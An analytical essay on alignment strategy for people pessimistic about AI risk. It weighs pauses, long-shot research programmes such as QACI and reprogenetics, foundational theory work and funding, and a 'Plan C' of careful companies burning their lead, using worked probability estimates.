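Larsen thought the strongest argument against buying time was that a slowdown might hold back careful developers and let reckless ones overtake them. Larsen and colleagues replied that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic probably had more than six months' lead over less careful rivals, and that measures such as outside audits could slow the whole industry. They also thought most of the danger came from having no solution to alignment at all, so they would accept a somewhat greater risk that a careless company built advanced AI first for a better chance that somebody found a solution.

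The more pessimistic a person is, the better this trade looks. Someone who thinks careful developers would succeed at alignment 80% of the time and careless ones 50% could lose 30 percentage points if the careless ones win. The hypothetical researcher who gives alignment a 1% chance on the present course can lose at most one point. She gives it an 80% chance after a long halt, so making such a halt two points more likely would raise her overall odds of success by about 1.6 points. The objection has more force against one company stopping alone. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, thinks this would waste a lead that the company could later use to work on alignment, although Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends limited pauses that end if no rival follows.

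Habryka's criticism of the 2022 proposal is harder to answer. He considered buying time one of the best uses of his own time, but he was "very terrified" of thousands of people attempting it. Telling people how powerful AI will be can make them want to build it. Vague alarm can lead to a fight over who controls the technology, or to clumsy rules like those he thought held back nuclear power without making it safer. He also feared that a community devoted to advocacy would start to exaggerate and then reason badly, even though somebody would still have to solve alignment.

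The multiplier also magnifies the harm done by anyone who makes these mistakes. If a campaigner has a 60% chance of delaying AI by 30 days and a 40% chance of hastening it by 30 days, her expected delay is 6 days, half of what she needs to justify leaving research. Part of Habryka's worry is out of date, since by late 2026 companies and governments already know that AI is powerful. His fear about exaggeration still applies, and probably more strongly now that campaigners believe they have less than a year.

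Other critics fear that a delay would last too long. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI progress depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably bring on an AI winter, a long collapse in funding and progress. On this view, never building superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate risk of extinction. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds the fear of a long delay strange and compares those who hold it to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case he never gets warm again. Grace argues that people are unlikely to forget about the technology if it is so valuable.

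wolajacy may well be right about the investment. But the argument weighs a lost future against a moderate risk, and a near-certain pessimist does not think the risk is moderate. If she believes that alignment is fifty years away, an AI winter of forty years is close to what she is asking for.

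## The case for long shots

A pessimist may doubt both that campaigners can win decades of delay and that ordinary alignment research can succeed without that delay. She then has a reason to prefer projects with very uncertain results, even if they achieve less on average. Similarly, a football team that is a goal down in the last minute sends its goalkeeper forward for a corner. This makes the other side more likely to score again, but losing by two goals is usually no worse than losing by one.

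### Why the losing side should want variance

Suppose a research agenda gets a score for how far it advances alignment, and humanity survives only if the score reaches 5. Scores are normally distributed. A safe agenda has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while a wild agenda has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.5. The safe agenda has to beat its mean by four standard deviations to reach 5, which happens about 3 times in 100,000. The wild one has to beat its mean by only two, which happens about 2 times in 100.

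| Score needed | Safe agenda succeeds | Wild agenda succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 34% |
| 1.67 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |

The wild agenda is about 700 times as likely as the safe agenda to reach a score of 5, even though it achieves nothing on average. If a score of 1 were enough, the safe agenda would be better. So an optimist and a pessimist should fund different projects even if they agree about what each project is likely to produce.

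The factor of 700 is sensitive to the safe agenda's spread, though. If that spread were 2 instead of 1, the safe agenda would reach 5 exactly as often as the wild one. A pessimist who prefers the wild agenda by a wide margin must be confident that ordinary research won't do much better than she expects, which is a stronger belief than expecting it to fail.

Several long shots may be much better than one. If ten research agendas each have about a 2.3% chance of success and succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 21%. But if all ten depend on the same mistaken idea about how minds work, they do little better than a single agenda.

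### When failure does damage

The example also assumes that a failed long shot doesn't hurt anyone's other chances. This is true in a cup final, but in a league, goal difference can decide the title, so the second goal may matter. In alignment research, a failed long shot can use up money and talented people, discredit the field, or speed up dangerous AI.

Let *s* be the chance that the long shot works, *q* the chance of survival by every other route, and *d* the fraction of *q* that a failure destroys on average. Then

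P(survival with the long shot) = *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)*q*

This is higher than *q* whenever

*d* < [*s* / (1 − *s*)] / [*q* / (1 − *q*)]

The most damage a person should tolerate from a long shot is therefore the chance that it works divided by the chance of surviving some other way.

| Chance the long shot works | Tolerable damage if other routes give 1% | If they give 5% | If they give 50% |
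|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | Any amount | 44% | 2.3% |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.19% | 0.01% |

Someone who sees a 1% chance of success by other means should take a long shot with a 2.3% chance, even if its failure would eliminate that 1%. Near-certain pessimists therefore have reason to take risks that an optimist should refuse.

But few real projects plausibly have a 2.3% chance of saving the world. If the chance is one in a thousand, the same pessimist should accept losing at most a tenth of her other hopes. The limit is lower for the invented researcher who gives a halt a 5% chance, because her overall chance of survival is about 5%. If her project had a one-in-ten chance of causing a scandal that reduced her remaining hope by a fifth, the expected loss would be 2% of that hope, slightly too much for a one-in-a-thousand long shot.

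### Playing to your outs

Ladish, who wanted a less gloomy slogan than "death with dignity", borrowed "playing to your outs" from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind should work out which cards could still win her the game, her outs, and play so that one of them would win if she drew it. If she gives in to the temptation to limit her losses instead, she will usually just lose more slowly. If only two of the 40 cards left in her deck can save her, she should play as though the next card will be one of those two, because she loses with any of the other 38 whatever she does.

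Yudkowsky's 2022 post seems to forbid exactly this. He imagined someone with a clever scheme who admits that it is almost certainly misguided, but says that everybody is dead anyway if it doesn't work, so she may as well act as if it will. Yudkowsky gave several reasons to refuse. The first is that people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. Each time they meet another fact that would doom the plan, they assume that away too. If a plan needs five independent assumptions and each has a 20% chance of being true, all five hold with a probability of

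0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 0.03%

A planner who makes five unlikely assumptions is almost certainly preparing for a world she doesn't live in. Yudkowsky added that the argument from expected utility could justify staking everything on an unlikely assumption at most once.

His second reason is that plans in an untested field look better than they are. He thought a scheme that seemed to him certain to work might have a 50% chance in practice, and one that seemed to have a 40% chance would have practically none. Some discount of this kind is surely right. Suppose that one wild scheme in a thousand would work, and that a good judge approves 90% of the workable schemes and only 5% of the unworkable ones. Fewer than 2% of the schemes she approves would work, because so many more schemes are unworkable than workable.

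He also expected desperate schemes to do harm. Someone who answers every objection with "otherwise we're doomed" has stopped listening, including to warnings about side effects, and her scheme takes resources from more realistic work.

Ladish called his strategy identical to Yudkowsky's and wanted to change only the mindset. He warned against conditioning on "comfortable improbabilities", but thought it was legitimate to work on one necessary part of a plan even if the other parts probably won't be ready in time.

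Yudkowsky's multiplication still applies to that defence. A plan with five necessary parts, each with a 20% chance, has the same 0.03% chance of success as a plan with five convenient assumptions. Doubling the chance of one part raises the total only to 0.06%. The two attitudes differ in whether the researcher remembers the 0.03% when she compares her plan with others and counts the harm it could do. If every other plan is worse, she can pursue this one without deceiving herself.

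The card player can ignore the 38 losing cards because she knows what is in her deck. Commenters on Ladish's post pointed out that nobody knows all of humanity's outs, so a person playing to the ones she can think of may wreck others that she hasn't noticed. Suppose that a known plan has a 1% chance of success and that undiscovered routes have a combined 2% chance. A reckless push that doubles the known plan's chance but halves that of the undiscovered routes leaves the total at 3%. Another commenter doubted that the slogan would work for a crowd, imagining a hundred people each pursuing a different out and getting in one another's way.

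The two views are therefore compatible in theory but lead to somewhat different behaviour. Yudkowsky expected any rescue to come from an unforeseen direction, which favours staying flexible and keeping resources for it. Ladish worried more that constant criticism would stop people from looking for plans at all, and mentioned a leading alignment researcher whose motivation it had hurt. A commenter replied that it is much easier to devise a plan that does huge damage than one that solves the problem, so a slogan that inspires many good plans and a few terrible ones could still do net harm. The table of tolerable damage supports the commenter where a project can hurt others, but Ladish's advice seems better where failure would waste only the money and time of the people who tried.

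### MIRI's attempt to build on new foundations

MIRI's 2017 research programme was a bet of this kind. According to *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), the institute was looking for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" and for parts of cognition that people could understand as cognition. Soares said he was most excited about the search for practical foundations for alignable AI that did not rely on the usual kind of machine learning.

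This was a long shot because a small nonprofit had to find an alternative to the method the whole industry depended on, and make it work well enough for developers to build the first AGI systems on it. Success would have removed much of the difficulty that MIRI now describes, since developers would have been designing a mind instead of growing one.

By December 2019, MIRI was reporting steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the project to make it their main effort. Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved to new experiments. Soares wasn't sure whether they had carried out the project badly, the field was too difficult, or the theory was wrong. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to try again, because bad execution wouldn't show that the idea was wrong.

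MIRI does not publish costs for each project, but the programme was its largest research focus, and the institute expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in total in 2020, partly on moving its staff during the pandemic. A MIRI employee has since said that the research push of 2020 and 2021, apparently the last phase of this work, produced essentially nothing but was absolutely the right bet.

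The employee may be right, but the project's failure does little to settle the question, because a project with a one-in-fifty chance of success fails 98% of the time and a hopeless one always fails. How close the project came to succeeding would be better evidence. MIRI kept most of the work private by default for fear of helping people build dangerous AI. This reduced the damage the project could do, but it also left outsiders unable to learn much from its failure.

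Soares's reason for ending the project was that alignment has a deadline, so a team that is moving too slowly should give up and look for something with a real chance. A long shot wastes much less effort if the people pursuing it will drop it when progress is too slow. However, MIRI took at least three years to decide to stop. A similar programme begun now would reach the same stage around the end of 2029, well after Jurkovic's median date for superintelligence if nobody slows down.

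### A goal written as mathematics

Tamsin Leake founded Orthogonal, a small European nonprofit, in 2023 to pursue another ambitious idea. She wrote in *Orthogonal* that she expected significant progress within "months to years". She also wanted her group to supply the research that others were buying time for.

Orthogonal's plan had two parts. Its researchers would write down a goal as exact mathematics, such that an AI pursuing it would bring about a good world. They would then design an AI that takes a formal goal of this kind and acts on it. Their main candidate for the goal was QACI, short for question-answer counterfactual interval, which works roughly as follows:

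1. A person receives a file that contains a question and has a fixed period, say a day, in which to write a second file that contains an answer.
2. A formula picks out both files within a mathematical model of the physical world.
3. The formula then defines what the second file would have contained if the first had held a different question. Nobody has to ask that question in reality.
4. Each hypothetical answer can become part of the next hypothetical question, so a chain of these days can represent a very long period of reflection.
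5. At the end of the chain, the person states what the AI should pursue, and the AI's goal is to do whatever that turns out to be.

The plan uses files because they are easier to specify than most things people care about. *Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change* compares this with an AI built to maximise the quantity of diamonds. Its designers would have to define a diamond in terms of physics, in a way that still held whatever the AI later learned about physics. A file is a known string of data with a causal connection to a person. The drawback is that the person's values then decide everything, which Orthogonal accepted because the purpose was to implement human values.

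Leake and Persson's *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal* sets out the idea in full mathematical form. This makes it more exact than most proposals in the field, but it is still far from a working system. Even if the formula defines the right answer, computing that answer exactly would require working through possible histories of the world. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* describes the remaining task as designing an AI that acts well enough despite limited computing power.

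By a rough count, five things have to go right for the plan to work. The formula has to pick out the intended files. The person's long reflection has to reach a good result. A real AI has to approximate that result. Somebody has to build that AI before anyone builds a dangerous one. Finally, the AI has to be able to protect the world from the others. The plan's chance of success is Yudkowsky's 0.03% if each step has a 20% chance, but about 3% if each has a 50% chance, which would make it an excellent long shot. Nobody can say with confidence which figure is closer.

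Leake defended the work on the grounds that alignment may be hard, arguing that "if alignment is hard we need my plan". On her view, the difficulty of alignment is a fact of logic, the same in every possible future, so nobody can choose to save only the futures in which it is easy. She thought alignment was likely enough to be hard that working on the hard version was the better use of her time. Her argument avoids the convenient assumption that alignment is easy, but the difficulty of the problem doesn't make any particular solution more likely to work.

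QACI was cheap. The 2024 review estimates that between one and ten people worked on it, and lists $55,000 in publicly announced funding from the Survival and Flourishing Fund for 2023 and 2024. It lists about $6.4 million for research on controlling possibly misaligned models, more than a hundred times as much. For 2024, it lists one published work on QACI and no published critiques.

QACI passes the damage test as research, because the mathematics can hardly hurt anyone while it stays on paper, but it might fail the test badly at deployment. Leake envisaged an AI that takes a single action, probably creating a second AI that then takes over the world and steers it. If the formula were wrong, nobody would have a chance to correct it.

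It is unclear whether anyone was still working on QACI in 2026. Leake's LessWrong posts, under the name carado 1, announce Orthogonal's founding and formalise QACI, but they include no notice that Orthogonal has closed and no working design. A pessimist deciding whether to revive the project would have to ask why so few people examined it. It may be a good idea that few people heard of, or experts may have thought the remaining steps too remote to be worth their time.

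### Making people smarter

Yudkowsky and Soares want people to find ways to become smarter before anyone attempts alignment. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician who spent seven years at MIRI, is one of the most active advocates of this long shot. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026), he concluded that neither he nor anyone else alive was smart enough to solve alignment.

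Benson-Tilsen favours reprogenetics, the use of genetic selection or editing to influence the traits of future children. Scientists already have data on the genes and abilities of large numbers of people, and he thinks the data are probably good enough to make a future child likely to have a world-class intellect. Most of what is missing is stem-cell technology. One approach would be to grow eggs and sperm from other cells, which would let scientists select or edit the genome repeatedly before an embryo develops. Parents who want healthier children would want nearly the same technology, so it would attract money and users for reasons unrelated to AI.

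The obvious objection to reprogenetics is that the children have to grow up first. Benson-Tilsen answered it in an August 2026 post, *FAQ*. He concedes that reprogenetics is "almost totally useless" if AGI arrives within 15 years, but says no one should be very confident that it will.

Suppose that AGI has the same chance of arriving in each year and that its arrival means extinction. If more work on human intelligence would save the world in year 40 instead of year 50, the benefit is the chance that AGI first arrives between those dates:

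(1 − *h*)⁴⁰ − (1 − *h*)⁵⁰

Here *h* is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not already arrived. Benson-Tilsen does the calculation for *h* = 5% and 10%. The other two rows apply it to a lower and a higher value.

| Chance of AGI each year | Gain in the chance of survival |
|---|---|
| 2% | 8 points |
| 5% | 5 points |
| 10% | 1 point |
| 33% | 9 in 100 million |

The last row assumes that Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year holds for every later year too. On that assumption, speeding up reprogenetics by a decade is nearly worthless. But someone who gives that row 90% probability and the 5% row 10% would still estimate a gain of about half a percentage point, which would be very large for so small a field. Almost all of that gain comes from the possibility that the short forecasts are wrong.

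Benson-Tilsen thinks there is a large chance of this. In his view, current AI mostly copies abilities that people had already written down and remains far behind people at learning from little data and forming good new concepts. He also doubts that AI will greatly speed up the most important research, because writing code is not what holds that research back. Forecasters have since moved toward earlier dates, and Jurkovic's November estimate puts AGI around the end of 2027. Someone who accepts that estimate has to rest her hopes for reprogenetics mainly on a pause.

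The argument does work if there is a pause. If a halt kept the yearly chance of AGI down to 2%, the decade gained would be worth about eight points, or 0.4 points to someone who gives such a halt a 5% chance. Both posts treat a pause as a top priority for this reason, although *New cause area* adds that "in the long run, you still need an out". According to *FAQ*, if there is only one long-term out, having it ready a year sooner is worth as much as making the pause last a year longer. The smarter generation would then decide how to end the pause.

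These sums hold only if the smarter generation is certain to succeed. If its chance of success were only 50%, every gain in the table would halve. Benson-Tilsen hopes that if alignment is still too hard for them, they might find another way to avoid extinction, such as a stronger ban on AGI. He says he has left out the reasons why augmentation might increase the risk. One obvious reason is that some of these people might go to work for AI companies.

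Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen says he would join such an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but he is sceptical of anything smaller. Drugs, brain editing, transplanted stem cells and brain-computer implants all face the same difficulties. An adult brain has lost much of its flexibility, the skull and the blood-brain barrier make it hard to reach, and each experiment may take months or years to show whether it has raised anyone's intelligence. As of August 2026, he knew of no method feasible in the near term that he had strong reason to think would work.

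He argues that human intelligence amplification is badly neglected, and asks whether a newcomer would rather be the third person trying to speed it up or the 3,000th working on AI safety. This is a fair point about where one more person can make a difference, but it doesn't help with the deadline, because a child can't reach adulthood in two years however many people join the field.

The most radical form of augmentation is uploading, or whole brain emulation, in which engineers copy the structure of a person's brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. Soares has proposed it as an alternative to building AGI from scratch, partly because regulators could more easily tell whether it had succeeded. Uploaded researchers might also work much faster than biological ones. Benson-Tilsen thinks uploading would work eventually, but expects it to be extremely difficult, very dangerous and slower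 to develop than reprogenetics.

Some supporters of a halt have the same fear. Even a kind person might destroy humanity by accident if she became vastly more intelligent and lived through millions of years of thought while everyone else lived through one. Defenders of uploading suggest copying many people and enhancing them slowly, so that none gains too much power over the others. An upload at least begins with human values, which nobody knows how to give a machine. But nobody knows whether she would keep them through repeated improvements to her own mind, and alignment researchers have not answered that question for AI either.

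## The case for foundational research meant for later use

If smarter people ever take over the alignment problem, they will start from whatever their predecessors left them. A pessimist therefore has a reason to begin work that she does not expect to finish. A theory of agents and learning that needs another twenty years will not be ready by early 2028, Jurkovic's median date for superintelligence. But it could still matter if governments agree on a long pause, if superintelligence arrives later than forecast, or if someone else can continue the unfinished work. *Why I funded PIBBSS* gives much the same reason for a $25,000 grant to a group that supports basic research, saying that some of the work had a low chance of success but might prove critical if there was more time than the funder expected.

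### Concepts that different minds share

John Wentworth wants to know when two minds that observe the same world will arrive at the same concepts. If an AI has its own version of a concept people care about, engineers could in principle find it inside the system and point the AI's planning at it, which is roughly what Wentworth proposes in *The Plan* (2025). If the AI's concepts differ from ours, there may be nothing to find.

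His standard example is a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their motion, so after a short time an observer can predict nothing useful beyond what follows from the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume. This is as true for a superintelligence as for a person, so both have reason to think in terms of energy or temperature, however different their minds are.

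Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn this idea into a theorem. Let X₁ and X₂ be two observations, such as the states of two separate regions of the gas, and let Λ be a hidden quantity in somebody's model, such as the temperature. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Given Λ, neither observation carries any further information about the other: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
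- Either observation alone is enough to work out Λ: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a hidden quantity that meets the first condition. Alice can be certain that Bob's quantity determines hers, whatever his is, exactly when hers also meets the second condition. The second condition is necessary because Bob might use X₁ or X₂ itself as his hidden quantity, so Alice's has to be computable from either one. It is sufficient because any quantity that accounts for the whole connection must contain whatever X₁ and X₂ each reveal on their own. The theorem also holds approximately, which matters because exact natural latents are rare.

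By the end of 2025, Wentworth and Lorell were looking for the next step. Their theory can suggest which variables belong in a law about gases but not the law itself, and they don't yet know how a trained network stores its concepts. A commenter on Wentworth's update thought progress looked slow, and objected that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human brains work, so an AI might not share them. Those are the concepts alignment most needs, and nobody has shown that love is a natural latent of human behaviour in the way temperature is of a gas.

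### Learning in a world too big to model

In her learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy studies what can be proved about an agent that learns with limited computing power in a world more complicated than itself. Learning theorists often assume that the truth is among the hypotheses the learner considers. That assumption fails when the world contains other agents as complex as the learner, since each would need a complete model of the other. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy described infra-Bayesianism, a framework she developed with Alex Appel for such cases. Its hypotheses can leave parts of the world undescribed, and the agent guards against the worst case they allow.

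Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, gives the example of learning how a car moves without assuming anything about its driver. The learner predicts a set of possible next positions. A prediction is correct if it includes what happens and nothing that the true physics rules out. Kosoy proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, the best learner's worst-case number of mistakes over *N* rounds must either stay constant, grow like √*N*, or grow like *N*, depending on the hypotheses. Over a million rounds, the last two rates give roughly a thousand and a million mistakes, respectively.

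The agenda's latest result concerns decisions. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study a learner that chooses repeatedly among options while an adversary picks the outcome, within limits that the learner has to discover. They measure its performance by

regret = *T* × *V*\* − expected total reward

where *T* is the number of rounds and *V*\* is the average reward that the best option guarantees against any permitted adversary. In one special case, they found a learner that runs in a practical sense quickly (in polynomial time) and whose regret grows only about as fast as √*T*, so its average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Several slightly more general cases turn out to be NP-hard, which means that probably no efficient method exists. Kosoy and Pathak call this a small step towards alignment, and it is. Their learner faces a simple repeated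 choice, while a superintelligence would act in a world where some mistakes are irreversible.

### Minds that are part of the world they reason about

MIRI's older line of theory, agent foundations, starts from the fact that an AI is part of the world it reasons about. The AI may modify itself or meet copies of itself, and it has to be uncertain even about mathematics because it cannot compute everything. Logical induction, one of the main results, addresses this uncertainty about mathematics. MIRI explains it with an imagined market where a share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true. The algorithm's probabilities are the share prices, which it refines so that no efficient trading strategy with limited risk can earn unlimited profits.

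In 2024 MIRI parted with its agent foundations team because its leaders no longer had enough hope in the work to keep supporting it. Some of the researchers carried on, including Sam Eisenstat, who developed a theory of concepts called condensation. Abram Demski explained the theory in *Condensation* in November 2025, comparing it to an information desk where clerks keep answers in notebooks tagged with the questions they help to answer. For each visitor, the clerks must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. To keep the pile small, they should put material that several answers share into a shared notebook. For example, fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so a notebook on differential equations should have the tags of both.

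Eisenstat proved that any two nearly efficient ways of organising the same information use nearly equivalent variables, so their users could translate between them. Wentworth and Lorell reached a similar conclusion from different assumptions. This agreement is some evidence that both have found something real, although neither theorem shows that a trained AI organises its knowledge efficiently enough for the result to apply.

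In summer 2026, Eisenstat, Demski, Scott Garrabrant, Jeremy Gillen and Kaarel Hänni formed a team at Resolution, a new alignment nonprofit. They are building on condensation, studying trust and legitimacy, and looking for better foundations for game theory. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen writes that this work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and that delaying superintelligence is generally a higher priority. He still sees value in continuing "to chip away at the knowledge needed for alignment".

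### Work that more people cannot hurry

Soares gave an argument for starting such work early in 2022. He imagined that alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people join in. With *n* researchers, the work therefore takes at least

max(25, 1,000 / *n*) years

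Forty people could finish in 25 years, and 4,000 would need just as long.

Soares expects much conceptual work to take a long time even if many people work on it. In his reading of the history of science, a field often builds on slightly wrong ideas until a younger generation, trained in them, sees what is wrong. If alignment needs three such rounds, even a huge field will fail if it has only five years left. He also thinks talented newcomers tend to start new directions instead of speeding up existing ones.

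One objection is that adding engineers has sped up technology enormously in wartime. But those engineers usually knew what they were trying to build, and Soares thinks alignment researchers do not. A commenter also pointed out that nobody knows in advance which long pieces of research matter, and that work that can be divided among many people may be the way to find out. This weakens the case for putting everything into theory, though not the case for doing some of it.

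An early start matters mainly if there is a halt. Suppose a halt begins two years from now and has a 1% chance of breaking down each year. If theorists wait for it to begin, they need it to last 25 years, which has a 77.8% chance. If they start now, they need only 23 years, which has a 79.4% chance. For a pessimist who gives the halt a 5% chance of happening, starting now raises the chance of success by about 0.08 percentage points, provided that the finished theory works. That is a small gain for a whole field's work, but only the four people on the long pieces have to start early, which adds up to eight person-years of work.

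### Waiting for a better tool

There is also an argument for doing nothing yet. *Postponing research can sometimes be the optimal decision* considers a project whose results nobody can use for a long time, when a tool that speeds up research is on its way. Starting now is inefficient if

*t*(tool) + *d*(tool) ≤ *t*(use)

where *t*(tool) is the date when the tool arrives, *d*(tool) is how long the project takes with it, and *t*(use) is the date when people will apply the results. The post's example is a five-year study of how to exploit the natural resources of Uranus. If an AI tool will arrive in three years and cut the study to one year, and no spacecraft can reach Uranus to exploit it for thirty, then 3 + 1 ≤ 30 and the study should wait.

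For alignment, suppose that the theory needs 25 years of work at today's speed and that the tool arrives in two years. Someone who starts now and never uses the tool finishes in year 25, long after someone who waits for it. She could also start now and switch when the tool arrives, in which case she finishes slightly sooner than if she had waited:

| How much the tool speeds up research | Wait for the tool | Start now, then use it | Time saved by starting now |
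|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 14.5 years | 13.5 years | 1 year |
| 10 times | 4.5 years | 4.3 years | 10 weeks |
| 100 times | 2.25 years | 2.23 years | 1 week |

So a good enough tool makes a head start nearly useless. But the inequality also requires enough time between the tool's arrival and when people need the theory. If the tool is an advanced AI and superintelligence follows a year later, people need the theory in year three, and even a tenfold speed-up comes too late. In that case, postponing the research and starting it early both depend on a pause.

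The table also assumes that the tool speeds up every part of the work. Suppose 15 of the 25 years go into finding the right concepts, where the tool doesn't help, and ten go into proofs, which it speeds up tenfold. Someone who waits for the tool finishes in year 18. Someone who spends the next two years on concepts finishes in year 16, so she keeps her full two-year head start. The best work to do early is therefore whatever AI will be slowest to take over.

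Resolution, which is betting on automated research, said at its launch that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Kosoy and Pathak's paper is consistent with this, since they set up the problem and proved a bound that GPT-6 Astra then improved. Over a million rounds, the improvement cuts regret from about 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants. One example can't show how people and AI will divide the work in two years. The long serial pieces of research also may not stay as long once there are large numbers of AI researchers. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* proposes that progress depends partly on "parallelization technology", the means of dividing up work and combining the results. Better means could shorten some pieces that look serial today.

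Wentworth chooses not to wait because he thinks people will have to tell real progress from plausible rubbish when AI systems produce both. He expects human understanding to remain the main constraint and plans to keep working on foundational research until very late.

### What survives a gap

A halt might last longer than a career, so successors may have to work from written research alone. Good theorems can remain useful when passed on this way. *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* reports that one of Appel and Kosoy's algorithms forms beliefs in much the same way as logical induction, which MIRI had published almost a decade earlier. Other researchers have begun to build on infra-Bayesianism. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) includes a working agent that exactly matches an ordinary Bayesian learner when the two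 start with the same precise hypotheses.

Explanations of theoretical results age faster than the results themselves. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa now advise beginners to instead read *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a newer introduction by Brittany Gelb, because the notation in their original posts is obsolete. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* (2026) fills gaps in what Wentworth and Lorell have written. Its author can still ask Wentworth what he meant, but a reader in 2060 may not be able to.

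Much of what a good researcher knows is never written down. Resolution says that people learn to judge which theorems to prove through long experience and close mentorship, yet Gillen's team does not plan to recruit people who still need much mentoring. The team acknowledges that this could harm those people's opportunities, and hopes to take interns and junior researchers later.

The groups are small enough for this to matter. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online review of the field, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on that agenda full time. Kosoy's laboratory consisted of her and Appel when she tried to hire a third researcher. If each member of a two-person group has a 10% chance of leaving each year, independently of the other, there is a 42% chance that both will leave within ten years. For a group of ten, the chance that everyone will leave is about 1%.

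### Who pays for theory

Funding has been scarce for most of the time since MIRI changed course. Former members of its agent foundations team looked for a new institutional home, but an early attempt to set one up attracted only modest funding, and individuals had to apply for grants themselves. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy asked for about a year's salary and costs for the third researcher and raised nothing. Her group had spent about $400,000 in the previous year, from five sources that included MIRI and the British government's research agency ARIA.

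Resolution has greatly increased the funding available, at least to researchers who join it. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that Geoffrey Irving and others launched it in June under the name Sequent. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million of basic funding and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The basic funding alone would pay for Kosoy's group for 270 years at its earlier rate of spending. Confirming the grant took six weeks from the first conversation, which suggests that a shortage of money was not the only obstacle. Resolution points to a shortage of experienced researchers.

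The new money is less secure than its size suggests. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far, and Resolution hopes for more from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. In September, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that the next wave of funding depended on two such listings. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* also announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a fund that supports conceptual work among other things.

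A long halt could sharply reduce the value of AI companies and the fortunes that donors expect to give away. Funding for theory might then disappear just when theorists had time to use it. A funder who wants the work to last could set money aside beforehand. At its earlier rate of spending, a group the size of Kosoy's would cost about $10 million to support for 25 years, ignoring inflation and investment returns. Moskovitz gave MIRI that much in a single gift.

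## The case for ordinary alignment work in case no pause comes

Theoretical work that needs decades is mostly useful if the world secures a long pause. If no pause comes, much will depend on the alignment staff of whichever companies are about to build superintelligence. The essayist Scott Alexander thinks people worried about AI have begun to neglect this possibility. He sorts their plans into two groups, condensing a longer list by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation.

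Plan A is to win a global pause, preferably for decades. People would use the time to solve alignment, to augment human intelligence, or to strengthen the pause until it could last indefinitely. Plan C is for a world where that fails and companies keep racing:

1. Companies that take alignment seriously get as far ahead of the others as they can.
2. Just short of superintelligence, they pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts.
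3. They "burn the lead" by spending those months on alignment research, with help from the very advanced AI they have built by then.
4. They release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned, at the last moment before a less careful rival overtakes them.

The lead might be six months or only two. Alexander calls the plan dangerous, but finds it hard to think of a better one if no global pause comes in time. He writes that until about 2023, most people in AI safety gave Plan A a slim chance and prepared for Plan C. After ChatGPT alerted the public, people in the field put more effort into Plan A. Alexander thinks they were right to do so but have now gone too far, and that newcomers don't know anyone ever took Plan C seriously.

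He argues against a position he calls SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". As he describes it, its supporters hold that careful companies must stop even if their rivals won't, that employees of those companies should quit even if they work on alignment, and that countries should restrict AI without waiting for one another. He objects that this wrecks Plan C while making Plan A only minutely more likely, if at all.

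### How hopeless alignment is under Plan C

For a pessimist, the dispute depends mostly on *c*, the chance that Plan C produces an aligned superintelligence. Suppose, as the invented researcher does, that a long pause has a 5% chance of happening and would give humanity an 80% chance of survival. Suppose also that a SURA campaign would raise the chance of a pause to 8% but halve *c*, because careful companies would lose their lead and many of their best alignment staff. Then

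P(survival without the campaign) = 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × *c*

P(survival with the campaign) = 0.08 × 0.80 + 0.92 × *c*/2

| Chance that Plan C works | Survival without the campaign | Survival with it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32.5% | 20.2% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 11.0% |
| 4.9% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| 1% | 5.0% | 6.9% |

At 30% the campaign loses 12 points, and at 1% it gains about two. Two people who agree about politics can therefore want opposite things from an AI company if only one of them thinks its alignment team has a fair chance.

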